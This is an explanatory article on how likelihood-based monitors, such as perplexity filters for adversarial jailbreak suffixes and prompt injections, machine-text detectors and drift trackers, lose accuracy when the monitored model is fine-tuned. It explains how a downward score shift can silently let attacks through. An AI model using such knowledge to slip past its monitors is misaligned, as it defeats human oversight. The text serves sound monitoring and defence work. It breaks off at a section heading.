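# Reference-model drift: likelihood-based monitors when the deployed model is fine-tuned

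## What does a likelihood-based monitor compare?

A likelihood-based monitor is a program that checks a language model's inputs or outputs by computing how probable the text is under some language model, often a different one. Operators use them to catch manipulated prompts, recognise machine-written text, find test questions that leaked into a model's training data, and detect when a model has changed from an earlier version. Auditors and attackers use the same technique for membership inference, determining whether a particular document was in the training data. These uses developed in separate research fields that seldom cite one another.

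All likelihood-based monitors need a baseline, which is usually a reference model: a fixed model whose probabilities the monitor uses. The deployed model changes when its owner trains it further or swaps it for a newer one. If nobody adjusts the monitor, its scores no longer mean what they meant when it was set up. Reference drift is this growing mismatch between an unchanged reference model and a deployed model that its owner keeps updating.

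### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it. Such products soon become too small for a computer to store, so, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, explain, software adds logarithms instead. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the token. Its negative, averaged over a text of n tokens, is the loss, in nats per token (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, as the bit goes with base 2). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

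loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

perplexity = exp(loss)

In this example, each word of the sentence "The invoice is overdue" counts as one token, and the probabilities below are invented. The first model is a general one, and the second is the same model after further training on business letters.

| Token | Probability, general model | Log-probability | Probability, further-trained model | Log-probability |
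|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| invoice | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| is | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| overdue | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.04 | −3.22 |

Under the general model, the four probabilities multiply to one in a million, which gives a loss of 3.45 nats per token and a perplexity of 31.6. Under the further-trained model, they multiply to one in ten thousand, which gives a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. A perplexity of 10 means the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a pick among ten equally likely tokens. Most of the difference between the models comes from the word "invoice".

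Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin add that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies. A model that splits "overdue" into "over" and "due" averages over five tokens, while one that keeps the word whole averages over four.

On the invoice sentence the two models differ by 1.15 nats per token. To compare the models in general, one has to average such differences over a great deal of text, and the result depends on whose text it is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-probability advantage of one distribution over another on text drawn from the first:

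KL(P‖Q) = average of [ln P(text) − ln Q(text)], for text drawn from P

A toy language from Jurafsky and Martin has three words: red, green and blue. Model A gives each a probability of 1/3, while model B gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On text that B generates, B's average loss is 0.64 nats per token and A's is 1.10, so KL(B‖A) is 0.46. On text that A generates, A's loss is again 1.10 but B's is 1.61, so KL(A‖B) is 0.51. The two directions differ, so anyone who builds an alarm on KL divergence has to choose one. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

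### Thresholds and error rates

To turn scores into alarms, a monitor needs a threshold, the score at which it flags a case. Suppose four harmless prompts have perplexities of 12, 18, 33 and 40, and three attacks have perplexities of 30, 90 and 400. A perplexity filter with a threshold of 35 catches two of the three attacks and flags one of the four harmless prompts, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 28 catches the remaining attack but raises the false positive rate to 50%.

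Operators often first decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then derive the threshold from harmless texts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity filter whose designers set the threshold this way, using a set of benign emails.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random case that should raise an alarm scores higher than a random one that should not. It does not depend on the choice of threshold. The example has twelve pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, and the attack scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

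If all seven perplexities double, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold of 35 flags three of the four harmless prompts. A monitor can therefore become unusable at its current threshold while its AUROC holds steady. Doubling a perplexity adds ln 2 to the loss, so every loss rises by the same amount. A change that is about equal for both groups is a common shift, and a new threshold corrects it. If the scores of the two groups move closer together, the monitor has lost separation, which a new threshold cannot restore.

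### Four arrangements

Monitors differ in which model computes the probabilities and in what they compare the result with.

Some likelihood-based monitors score prompts or outputs with a fixed outside model. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for filtering what enters and leaves a language model, does this to detect adversarial suffixes, which are strings of near-gibberish that an optimisation program appends to a forbidden request so that the model complies. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Jailbreak Protection*, the check uses gpt2-large, a version of the 2019 model GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of the beginning and the end of each prompt of more than 20 words. It treats the prompt as an attack if either value exceeds the default threshold of 1845.65, which is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 attack prompts that the developers generated. Alon and Kamfonas (2023),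 in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, had already used GPT-2 to score attacks meant for much larger chat models.

Many detectors of machine-written text have the same structure but examine outputs instead of prompts. A typical one flags text that is too predictable. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) distinguishes the generating model, which wrote the text, from the measurement model, which supplies the probabilities. The two can be the same model, but a detector's operator often has no access to the generating model and must use another as a proxy.

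(b) The deployed model scores a text itself, and the monitor compares the score with a threshold set using an earlier version. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, describe a "self-perplexity filter" that fits this pattern once its model changes. A prompt passes if its loss is below a threshold T. They set T at the highest loss for any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that ordinary wording does not trigger the filter even when the request is harmful. A second variant tests each ten-token stretch of the prompt separately, because averaging over a long prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. The filter need not add computation, since the model already computes these probabilities when it generates an answer. Because there is no separate reference model, only T still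 comes from the earlier version after an update.

(c) The monitor subtracts the deployed model's score from a reference model's. Membership inference shows why one would want this. A text that was in the training data (a member) tends to have a lower loss than a comparable text that was not (a non-member), but a commonplace sentence has a low loss in any case. A second model supplies the correction. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compute for each token

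Δ = loss under the reference model − loss under the fine-tuned model

The invoice sentence has a Δ of 3.91 at "invoice", 0.69 at "overdue" and zero at the other two words when the general model is the reference. The usual reference is the pre-trained model that the owner fine-tuned to produce the deployed one, so Δ isolates what the fine-tuning added. Many earlier methods average Δ over the text. Chen and colleagues slide a window along the text and count the positions that favour membership, so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate. An alarm based on KL divergence averages Δ over texts that the deployed model generates. Contamination detectors, which search for test questions in a model's training data, may use the deployed model's score alone or compare it with a reference model's score.

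(d) The monitor compares the deployed model with its own snapshot, which is either a stored earlier version or a stored record of its probabilities. The purpose is to detect change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor for customers who can reach a model only through an API, the interface over which a provider sells access. The customer sends the letter "x" several times, asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens. The customer repeats this later. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a token's earlier and later mean log-probability, averaged over all tokens in the record.

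Identical requests return slightly different numbers even from an unchanged model, partly because the server batches each request with other people's and partly because successive requests may go to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore use a permutation test. They pool the two sets of recordings, repeatedly split the pool at random, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the one between the original sets. If that happens rarely enough, they conclude that the model or the machinery serving it has changed.

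### How deployed models change

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example texts by lowering its loss on them. Dawkins and colleagues used it to make four models write like social media users, training them on 800 or 2,000 tweets at an estimated cost of between 3 cents and 26 dollars per model. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own outputs, weighted by a reward, so that outputs with a high reward become more probable. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. RL can also run on a model already in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

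Both kinds of training can use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and add the product of two thin, trainable matrices to some of the weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. It involves no training, but the rounding shifts the model's probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues point out that API providers might quantize a model quietly, or switch to a lighter one at busy times. One update can combine several of these changes. For example, Dawkins and colleagues trained two of their four models as adapters on top of 4-bit weights.

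The largest step is replacement by a new version. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5 in its API on December 11, 2026 and recommends gpt-6.1-sol as the successor. It gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown, and it shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions along with their base model. A hosted model used as a reference model is subject to the same schedule.

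### Which part goes stale

An outside scorer such as gpt2-large gives a prompt the same perplexity before and after the update, because the deployed model plays no part in the calculation. The threshold can still become outdated, because its designers chose it using the attacks and harmless prompts they had at the time, and the updated model may be open to different attacks or attract different users. When the outside model scores outputs, the texts also change, because the updated model writes differently. The threshold and the choice of reference model are then both based on writing that the deployed model no longer produces.

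In a self-scoring filter, the scoring model changes but the threshold does not. In the invoice example, a filter with a perplexity threshold of 20, set for the general model, would have flagged the sentence before the further training but would let it through afterward.

If a monitor subtracts one model's score from another's, its reference model becomes outdated as the deployed model is fine-tuned. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on customer letters in January and on program code in June. If the reference is the original pre-trained model, a score computed in July mixes the effects of both rounds. To measure the effect of the June data alone, the bank would need to have kept a snapshot of the model from May. Any threshold the bank set on the January differences would also be out of date.

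Comparison with a snapshot still works when the model is updated, because it is meant to raise an alarm at that point. Once the operator accepts the new version, the snapshot is out of date. The accepted change keeps setting off the alarm, so a later, unwanted change can go unnoticed until somebody records a new snapshot.

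## Why do the scores change when the deployed model is updated?

When a fixed outside scorer rates the deployed model's output, an update to the deployed model can raise or lower the average score. That average depends on how predictable the deployed model's writing is in itself and on how much the model differs from the scorer. An update usually changes both, sometimes in opposite directions, so the output can score as more normal even though the model has moved away from the scorer.

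### Text that the deployed model wrote

Call the deployed model p and the reference model q. The log-probability of any text under q can be split in two by adding and subtracting ln p:

−ln q(text) = −ln p(text) + [ln p(text) − ln q(text)]

Now average over texts that p generates. The bracket becomes the KL divergence from the previous section. The term before it becomes the entropy of p, written H(p), which is the model's average loss on its own output. Entropy is high if the model spreads its probability over many continuations and low if it nearly always picks the same one. The result, per token, is

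expected loss under q = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Because the divergence is never negative, no other model can predict p's writing better on average than p does.

Suppose, for example, that a vocabulary has two tokens, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The deployed model starts as an exact copy, and an update then changes its probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Before the update | After the update |
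|---|---|---|
| Deployed model p | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Entropy H(p) | 0.611 | 0.325 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0 | 0.116 |
| Expected loss under q | 0.611 | 0.441 |

The divergence rises by 0.116 nats, but the entropy falls by 0.286, so the loss under q falls. More of the output now consists of the token that is more likely under q. With an alarm for unusually surprising output, the changed model would score as more normal than the exact copy. An update to (0.5, 0.5) would instead have raised the loss to 0.780, despite a smaller divergence of 0.087.

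Changes in the two terms can also cancel exactly. Suppose q gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the deployed model again starts as a copy of q. After an update, the model gives the first two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. Its entropy falls from 1.040 to 0.693 and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.347, so the expected loss under q stays at 1.040.

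In these formulas p is the set of probabilities the sampler actually uses, so changing the sampling settings can have the same effect as training. Temperature, for example, sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns (0.7, 0.3) into about (0.84, 0.16), and the loss under q drops from 0.611 to 0.488 with no change in the weights.

When a model scores its own output, the divergence is zero and only the entropy remains. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that this holds for individual long texts as well as on average. As a text gets longer, its loss under the model that wrote it converges to the average entropy of the token distributions along that text, even though each token depends on the earlier ones. The proof needs only a lower limit on the token probabilities, which practical models satisfy. Different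 texts can still have different average entropies, so their scores can converge to different numbers.

Training often lowers entropy a good deal. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared Llama-2 and Llama-3 base models with their alignment-tuned versions, which had been through the instruction training and RL that turn a base model into an assistant. It measured the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Tuning reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5, or about 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token, and the reduction could reach a factor of ten at the start of an answer. If the base model is the reference, the tuned model's output will have a lower loss than the base model's own output, unless the tuned model's divergence from the base model is larger than this drop in entropy.

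RL on problems with checkable answers seems to follow the two-token example closely. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math and Llama-3.2 models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They sampled solutions to test problems at several points in training and scored them with the unchanged base model. The perplexity of these solutions kept falling. When they used the model in training to score solutions the base model had written beforehand, perplexity kept rising for both correct and incorrect solutions. The two-token example shows the same asymmetry, with the loss on the old model's text rising from 0.611 under the old model to 0.765 under the new one.

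Nguyen and colleagues trace this to how RL samples answers. The model learns only from answers it produces, so a likely answer gets frequent, large updates and a rare one gets few. If two answers are both correct, training tends to favor the one that was more probable at the start. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, that problem contributes no update.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result on a much smaller sample of two competition problems with 16 responses per model. Under the base model, the perplexities of the RL-trained model's responses matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses.

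Entropy doesn't always fall, though. In *UloRL* (2025), it fell during ordinary RL runs on all three models tested, but rose when training skipped those tokens in correct answers to which the model already assigned a very high probability. Supervised fine-tuning can also raise the loss under q. If the new training texts contain many terms to which q assigns low probability, the divergence can grow by more than the entropy falls. Knowing only that a model was updated is therefore not enough to predict whether its scores will rise or fall.

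### Prompts and benchmark questions

Perplexity filters on prompts, contamination detectors and membership inference all score text that the deployed model did not write. Let D be the distribution of that text. The same decomposition gives

expected loss under q = H(D) + KL(D‖q)

expected loss under p = H(D) + KL(D‖p)

As long as users send the same kinds of text, only the second line changes with an update. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the expected value of Δ, the difference that membership inference uses:

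expected Δ = KL(D‖q) − KL(D‖p)

The main advantage of using two models is that the entropy of the text cancels out. Likelihoods from a single model can be misleading. For example, an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, gives higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this by the lower entropy of the house numbers, which are simpler images. Even a perfect model of the photographs could give the house numbers higher likelihoods. They argue that detectors based on a ratio of two likelihoods do better because the entropy cancels on average, though not for each image. Their argument is theoretical, and they accept that poor model fit may also be part of the explanation.

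Cancelling the entropy does not remove reference drift, because KL(D‖p) still changes with every update. In the two-token example, one text could use both tokens equally often and another could use the first token 95% of the time.

| Text | Loss under q | Loss under p, before | Loss under p, after | Δ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 0.780 | 0.780 | 1.204 | −0.424 |
| 95% first token | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.215 | +0.184 |

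Before the update, Δ is zero for both texts. Afterward, it is lower for the first and higher for the second, which can happen even if neither text was in the training data. A membership test that treats a high Δ as evidence of training would be more likely to classify the second text as a member, only because it resembles what the updated model tends to write.

There is some evidence that updates affect prompts unevenly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tracked the entropy of a model's predictions, which is lower when the predictions are more concentrated, on the tokens of both prompts and the model's own answers. Entropy fell on both, and it fell faster on prompts from the domain of the training problems than on other prompts. Lower entropy does not always mean lower loss, since a model can become confident about the wrong token. But an update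 that concentrates predictions more in one domain than in another is unlikely to change all scores by the same amount.

### Common shift and lost separation

How much harm an update does to a monitor depends on whether the scores of harmless and harmful cases move together. A standard model from signal detection makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose that higher scores are more suspicious, and that the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width. Measure everything in standard deviations from the harmless average. Let c be the threshold, d′ the gap between the two averages, and Φ(x) the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, give the formulas:

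false positive rate = 1 − Φ(c)

detection rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

A false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold c of 2.33. At that threshold, a monitor with a gap of 2 catches 37% of harmful cases. Its AUROC is 0.92. An update could shift every score by the same amount while the threshold stays at 2.33.

| Common shift, in standard deviations | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
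|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 9.2% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |
| +2 | 37% | 95% | 0.92 |

An upward shift is easy to notice because operators soon complain about false alarms. A downward shift is more dangerous because it produces fewer alarms, which operators may mistake for good news. After a shift of −1, the monitor misses about nine harmful cases in ten. In either case, moving the threshold by the size of the shift restores the original error rates.

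A small change in a model's probabilities can shift its scores by a standard deviation. For example, if the losses of harmless texts have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, doubling the perplexity adds 0.69 nats, or 1.4 standard deviations, and raises the false positive rate from 1% to 17%.

Lost separation behaves differently. In the next table the harmless scores stay put and the harmful ones move toward them.

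| Gap d′ | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% |

With a gap of 0.5, an operator must accept a false positive rate of 20% to get back to catching 37% of harmful cases. To restore both original rates, the operator needs a different score, such as one computed with a newer reference model.

Trained detectors of machine-written text show both problems when the subject matter changes. These detectors are classifiers that don't rely on a reference model's probabilities, and the tests didn't involve updating a deployed model, so the results apply to reference drift only by analogy. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a case close to a pure common shift. In a new domain, the detector still separated human from machine text very well, but its scores had shifted so far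 that the default threshold of 0.5 was badly wrong.

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) held out one domain of text at a time and tested detectors on it. One detector had a high AUROC, but at a usable threshold it labelled most human texts from unseen domains as machine-written, often with near-certainty. Many of the human texts had scores as extreme as the machine texts, so a threshold strict enough to stop flagging them would also have missed the machine texts.

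AUROC can miss this because it covers every threshold, including those with false positive rates that no operator would tolerate. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a version that gives most weight to low false positive rates, with the weight falling by half at a false positive rate of 5%. A simpler precaution is to report both the AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they apply an old risk model to new patients. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses a Silesian intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift, which can be corrected by re-estimating the baseline risk, from structural drift, which requires a new model. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between eras. But a model fitted to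 earlier patients ranked later ones about as well as before, and its main error was overestimating their risk. The individual changes had partly cancelled out. The same could happen with a language model. Many token probabilities may change a lot while the scores of whole texts mostly shift by a similar amount. Finding out whether this happens requires a test on both groups of texts.

### Why a stable average is not enough

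A steady average score is not enough reason to leave the monitor alone, partly because the model's output can change without moving the average. In the three-token example, the average stayed at 1.040 while the model stopped producing a quarter of its former output.

Work on image models ran into the same difficulty. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking whether the likelihood of new data is typical of the model, so that data can fail by being too probable as well as too improbable. This check would detect the two-token update, where the loss drops from 0.611 to 0.441, but not the three-token update. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out, very different data can have similar likelihoods if a change in entropy offsets a change in divergence.

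Even without any such offset, rare cases barely affect the average over all traffic. Suppose 1% of prompts are attacks and their average score falls from 2 standard deviations above the harmless average to 0.5. The detection rate drops from 37% to 3.4%, but the average over all prompts moves by only 0.015 standard deviations. A change that small would take about 18,000 independent prompts to reach two standard errors, and a slight change in what ordinary users ask could easily hide it.

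The spread of the scores matters too. If the harmless scores keep the same average but their standard deviation grows by half, a threshold set for 1% false positives gives 6%. A useful check therefore rescores labelled examples from both groups after each update and covers the tail of the harmless scores as well as their middle.

### Heavy tails and dependence between tokens

Normal curves make the arithmetic easy, but real scores can have heavier tails, with extreme values more common than in a normal distribution. Membership-inference researchers have measured such tails in the differences between two models' losses.

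The effect on a monitor depends on how its designers chose the threshold. For example, the scores might follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. At 2.33 standard deviations, the threshold the normal formula gives for a 1% false positive rate, the actual rate is 1.4%, which is fairly close. The error is much larger at higher thresholds. At 4 standard deviations, the normal formula predicts about 3 false alarms in 100,000 cases, but the monitor would give about 300.

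Designers who set the threshold from actual harmless texts avoid that error, but they need a higher threshold, at 2.62 standard deviations. With a gap of 2 between the groups, the detection rate is then 18%, compared with 37% under normal curves. But shifting both groups by 1 raises the false positive rate to only 3.4%, compared with 9.2% under normal curves. The percentages in the earlier tables therefore illustrate how drift works, and they can be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a particular monitor.

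Dependence between tokens makes it harder to know how wide the curves are. If the losses of successive tokens were independent, the standard deviation of a text's average loss would shrink with the square root of its length, so a text 100 times as long would have a tenth of the spread. But surprising passages tend to cluster. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani, 2024) uses token losses from Google's PaLM 2 on long documents to estimate the Hurst parameter, which describes how far such dependence reaches. The parameter is 0.5 for independent losses. The estimate was 0.70 ± 0.09 for language and 0.79 for program code. At 0.70, a text 100 times as long has about a quarter of the spread instead of a tenth.

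Suppose a designer measures a standard deviation of 0.5 nats on harmless texts of 20 tokens and, assuming independence, expects 0.05 on texts of 2,000 tokens. If the Hurst parameter is 0.70, the actual standard deviation would be about 0.13. A threshold set for 1% false positives using the 0.05 estimate would then flag 18% of the long harmless texts, even if the model had not been updated.

A given drift also matters more for longer texts. With a correctly set threshold, a common shift of 0.1 nats raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.7% on the 20-token texts and to about 6% on the 2,000-token texts. After an update, a monitor that handles both short prompts and long documents can therefore seem almost unaffected on the prompts while producing several times as many false alarms on the documents.

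## How far does fine-tuning move a model's probabilities, and do they stay reliable?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually moves a model's probabilities much further than reinforcement learning (RL) does. With either method, the old and new models still agree on the most probable token at most positions. These measurements come mostly from research on forgetting or reasoning, and the experiments did not include a monitor, so they show how large the drift can be but not how many errors it would cause a monitor to make.

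### Distance from the starting model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had tuned models write answers by always taking the most probable token, then checked how the base model ranked each of those tokens in the same context. They compared Llama-2-7b with its chat version, which was trained with SFT and then RL from human feedback. Over 1,000 questions, the chat model's token was also the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of the same size, tuned with SFT alone, gave similar results. The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or the opening words of a refusal.

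*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the measurement for SFT and GRPO separately, using reasoning problems derived from programming contests.

| Training | Starting model's top choice | Second or third choice | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, about 114,000 examples | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO, about 10,000 prompts | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The two runs used different amounts of data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Ranks also don't capture some changes that affect a monitor. If the top token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95, its rank stays the same, but its loss falls by 0.64 nats.

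KL divergence measures such changes. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained small instruction-tuned models for two epochs (passes through the training data) and estimated KL(starting model‖trained model) on 100 test examples per task. They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT, one on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the other on correct answers the small model had written before training.

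| Starting model | Task | SFT, larger model's answers | SFT, own earlier answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Following instructions | 61.1 | 52.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | General knowledge | 48.4 | 39.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Arithmetic puzzles | 1,254.7 | 796.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Following instructions | 47.8 | 25.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | General knowledge | 9.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
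| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Arithmetic puzzles | 846.6 | 896.1 | 34.9 |

SFT on the larger model's answers moved the models 12 to 32 times as far as GRPO did. The paper gives no unit, but values in the hundreds make sense only as totals over whole responses. Only the GRPO runs included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. However, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that even without a penalty, RL reached a given accuracy with a smaller divergence than SFT. The comparison used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use under dozens of settings, with one epoch of RL or one to two of SFT.

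The divergence per token after RL can be tiny. In *The Imitation Game*, the smoothed divergence of Qwen3-8B from its starting model stayed below 0.004 during 190 steps of GRPO training. If this is an average per token, as is usual in RL software, the divergence over a response of 1,330 tokens (the average length at the end of training) would total about 5 nats.

A small divergence between the deployed model and the reference can come with a much larger change in a monitor's scores. Suppose both models give two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and an update moves the deployed model to 0.74 and 0.26. The divergence is only 0.004, but the expected loss of the deployed model's output under the reference falls by 0.034, more than eight times as much. The loss falls because the update lowers the entropy of the deployed model's output. A shift of that size would matter mainly on long documents.

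Operators cannot safely estimate the divergence from benchmark results either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence explained 71% of the variation in how much of their old skills their language models lost. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. When trained on general knowledge, for example, their Llama model lost more accuracy on other tasks after SFT on its own answers than after SFT on the larger model's answers, even though SFT on its own answers produced a smaller divergence.

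### Why RL usually stays closer

RL trains on the model's current outputs and lowers the probability of bad ones, while SFT does neither. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. Two of them, GRPO and a simpler RL method that learns only from correct answers, used the model's current outputs. The other two, SFT and a method called SimPO that also learns from bad answers, used a fixed set of texts. Both methods that used current outputs reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller divergence, whether or not they also learned from bad answers.

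RL mostly reweights answers the model was already likely to give. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions that neural networks do not meet exactly, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to whichever always-correct model diverges least from the starting model. SFT has no such tendency, because its example texts can be arbitrarily improbable under the starting model.

The source of the training texts may therefore predict drift better than the training method does. When Shenfeld and colleagues applied SFT to the outputs of an RL-trained model, the resulting model matched RL's balance between learning new skills and keeping old ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues got much less forgetting from SFT by generating new training answers at the start of every epoch. Generating the answers only once, before training, was not enough.

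RL methods also differ in how far they move a model's probabilities. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions on competition mathematics. It measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from the midpoint of their two distributions and cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the version trained with SimpleRL, a cautious form of GRPO, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions. With DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets improbable tokens gain probability faster, that share was just over 83%.

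RL made outputs more predictable under the base model in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, but it does not always do so. *SAGE* (2026) tested RL variants that encourage a model to explore unusual solutions. On two geometry problems, with 64 responses per model, these variants produced more responses with high perplexity under the base model than standard GRPO did, though two problems are a small sample.

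There is less evidence on preference training. The Llama 2 comparison measures the combined effect of preference training and the SFT before it, so it does not show how far preference training alone moved the model. The models in these distance measurements have at most 70 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models.

### Where in a response the change falls

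In both RL versions of Qwen2.5-32B, the divergence was on average largest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. In individual responses, large changes occurred throughout. The SFT version of the same base model diverged more than the RL versions along the whole response, but also most at the start. Lin and colleagues had found a similar decline in chat models, whose KL divergence from the base model shrank as the answer went on.

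Fine-tuning mostly changes predictions where the base model was unsure. *Nudging* (2024) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where tuning had changed the choice of token. DAPO was a partial exception because it also overrode confident predictions.

Fine-tuning can change what a model does by changing its top token choice at only a few positions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base and RL models' top choices differed at about 4% of positions. When the base model wrote the solutions but used the RL model's choice at those positions, it recovered 90.5% of the gain.

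Because the changes are unevenly distributed, an update's effect on a monitor depends on how much text the monitor averages over. Suppose an update changes the loss by 1 nat at 4% of positions and leaves the rest unchanged. The average over a long response moves by 0.04 nats, but the average over a ten-token window that contains two of the changed positions moves by 0.2. Short replies would also drift more per token than long ones, since a larger share of their tokens is near the start.

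### What calibration error measures

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. Pre-training encourages calibration because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next. RL rewards the model for good answers, whether or not its probabilities are accurate.

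Researchers usually test calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence is the probability of the letter it chooses, divided by the total probability of all the letters on offer. To compute the expected calibration error, they sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (group's share of all questions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

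Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The error is 0.155, or 15.5%. All of it is overconfidence, since the model is never less sure than it should be.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the result depends on how one draws the groups, and that a model can reach an error of zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. In the example, the model would give a confidence of 0.63 for every answer, which could not be used to tell which answers are wrong. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it does not detect a uniform inflation of confidence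 or a shift common to all of a monitor's scores.

### Overconfidence after tuning

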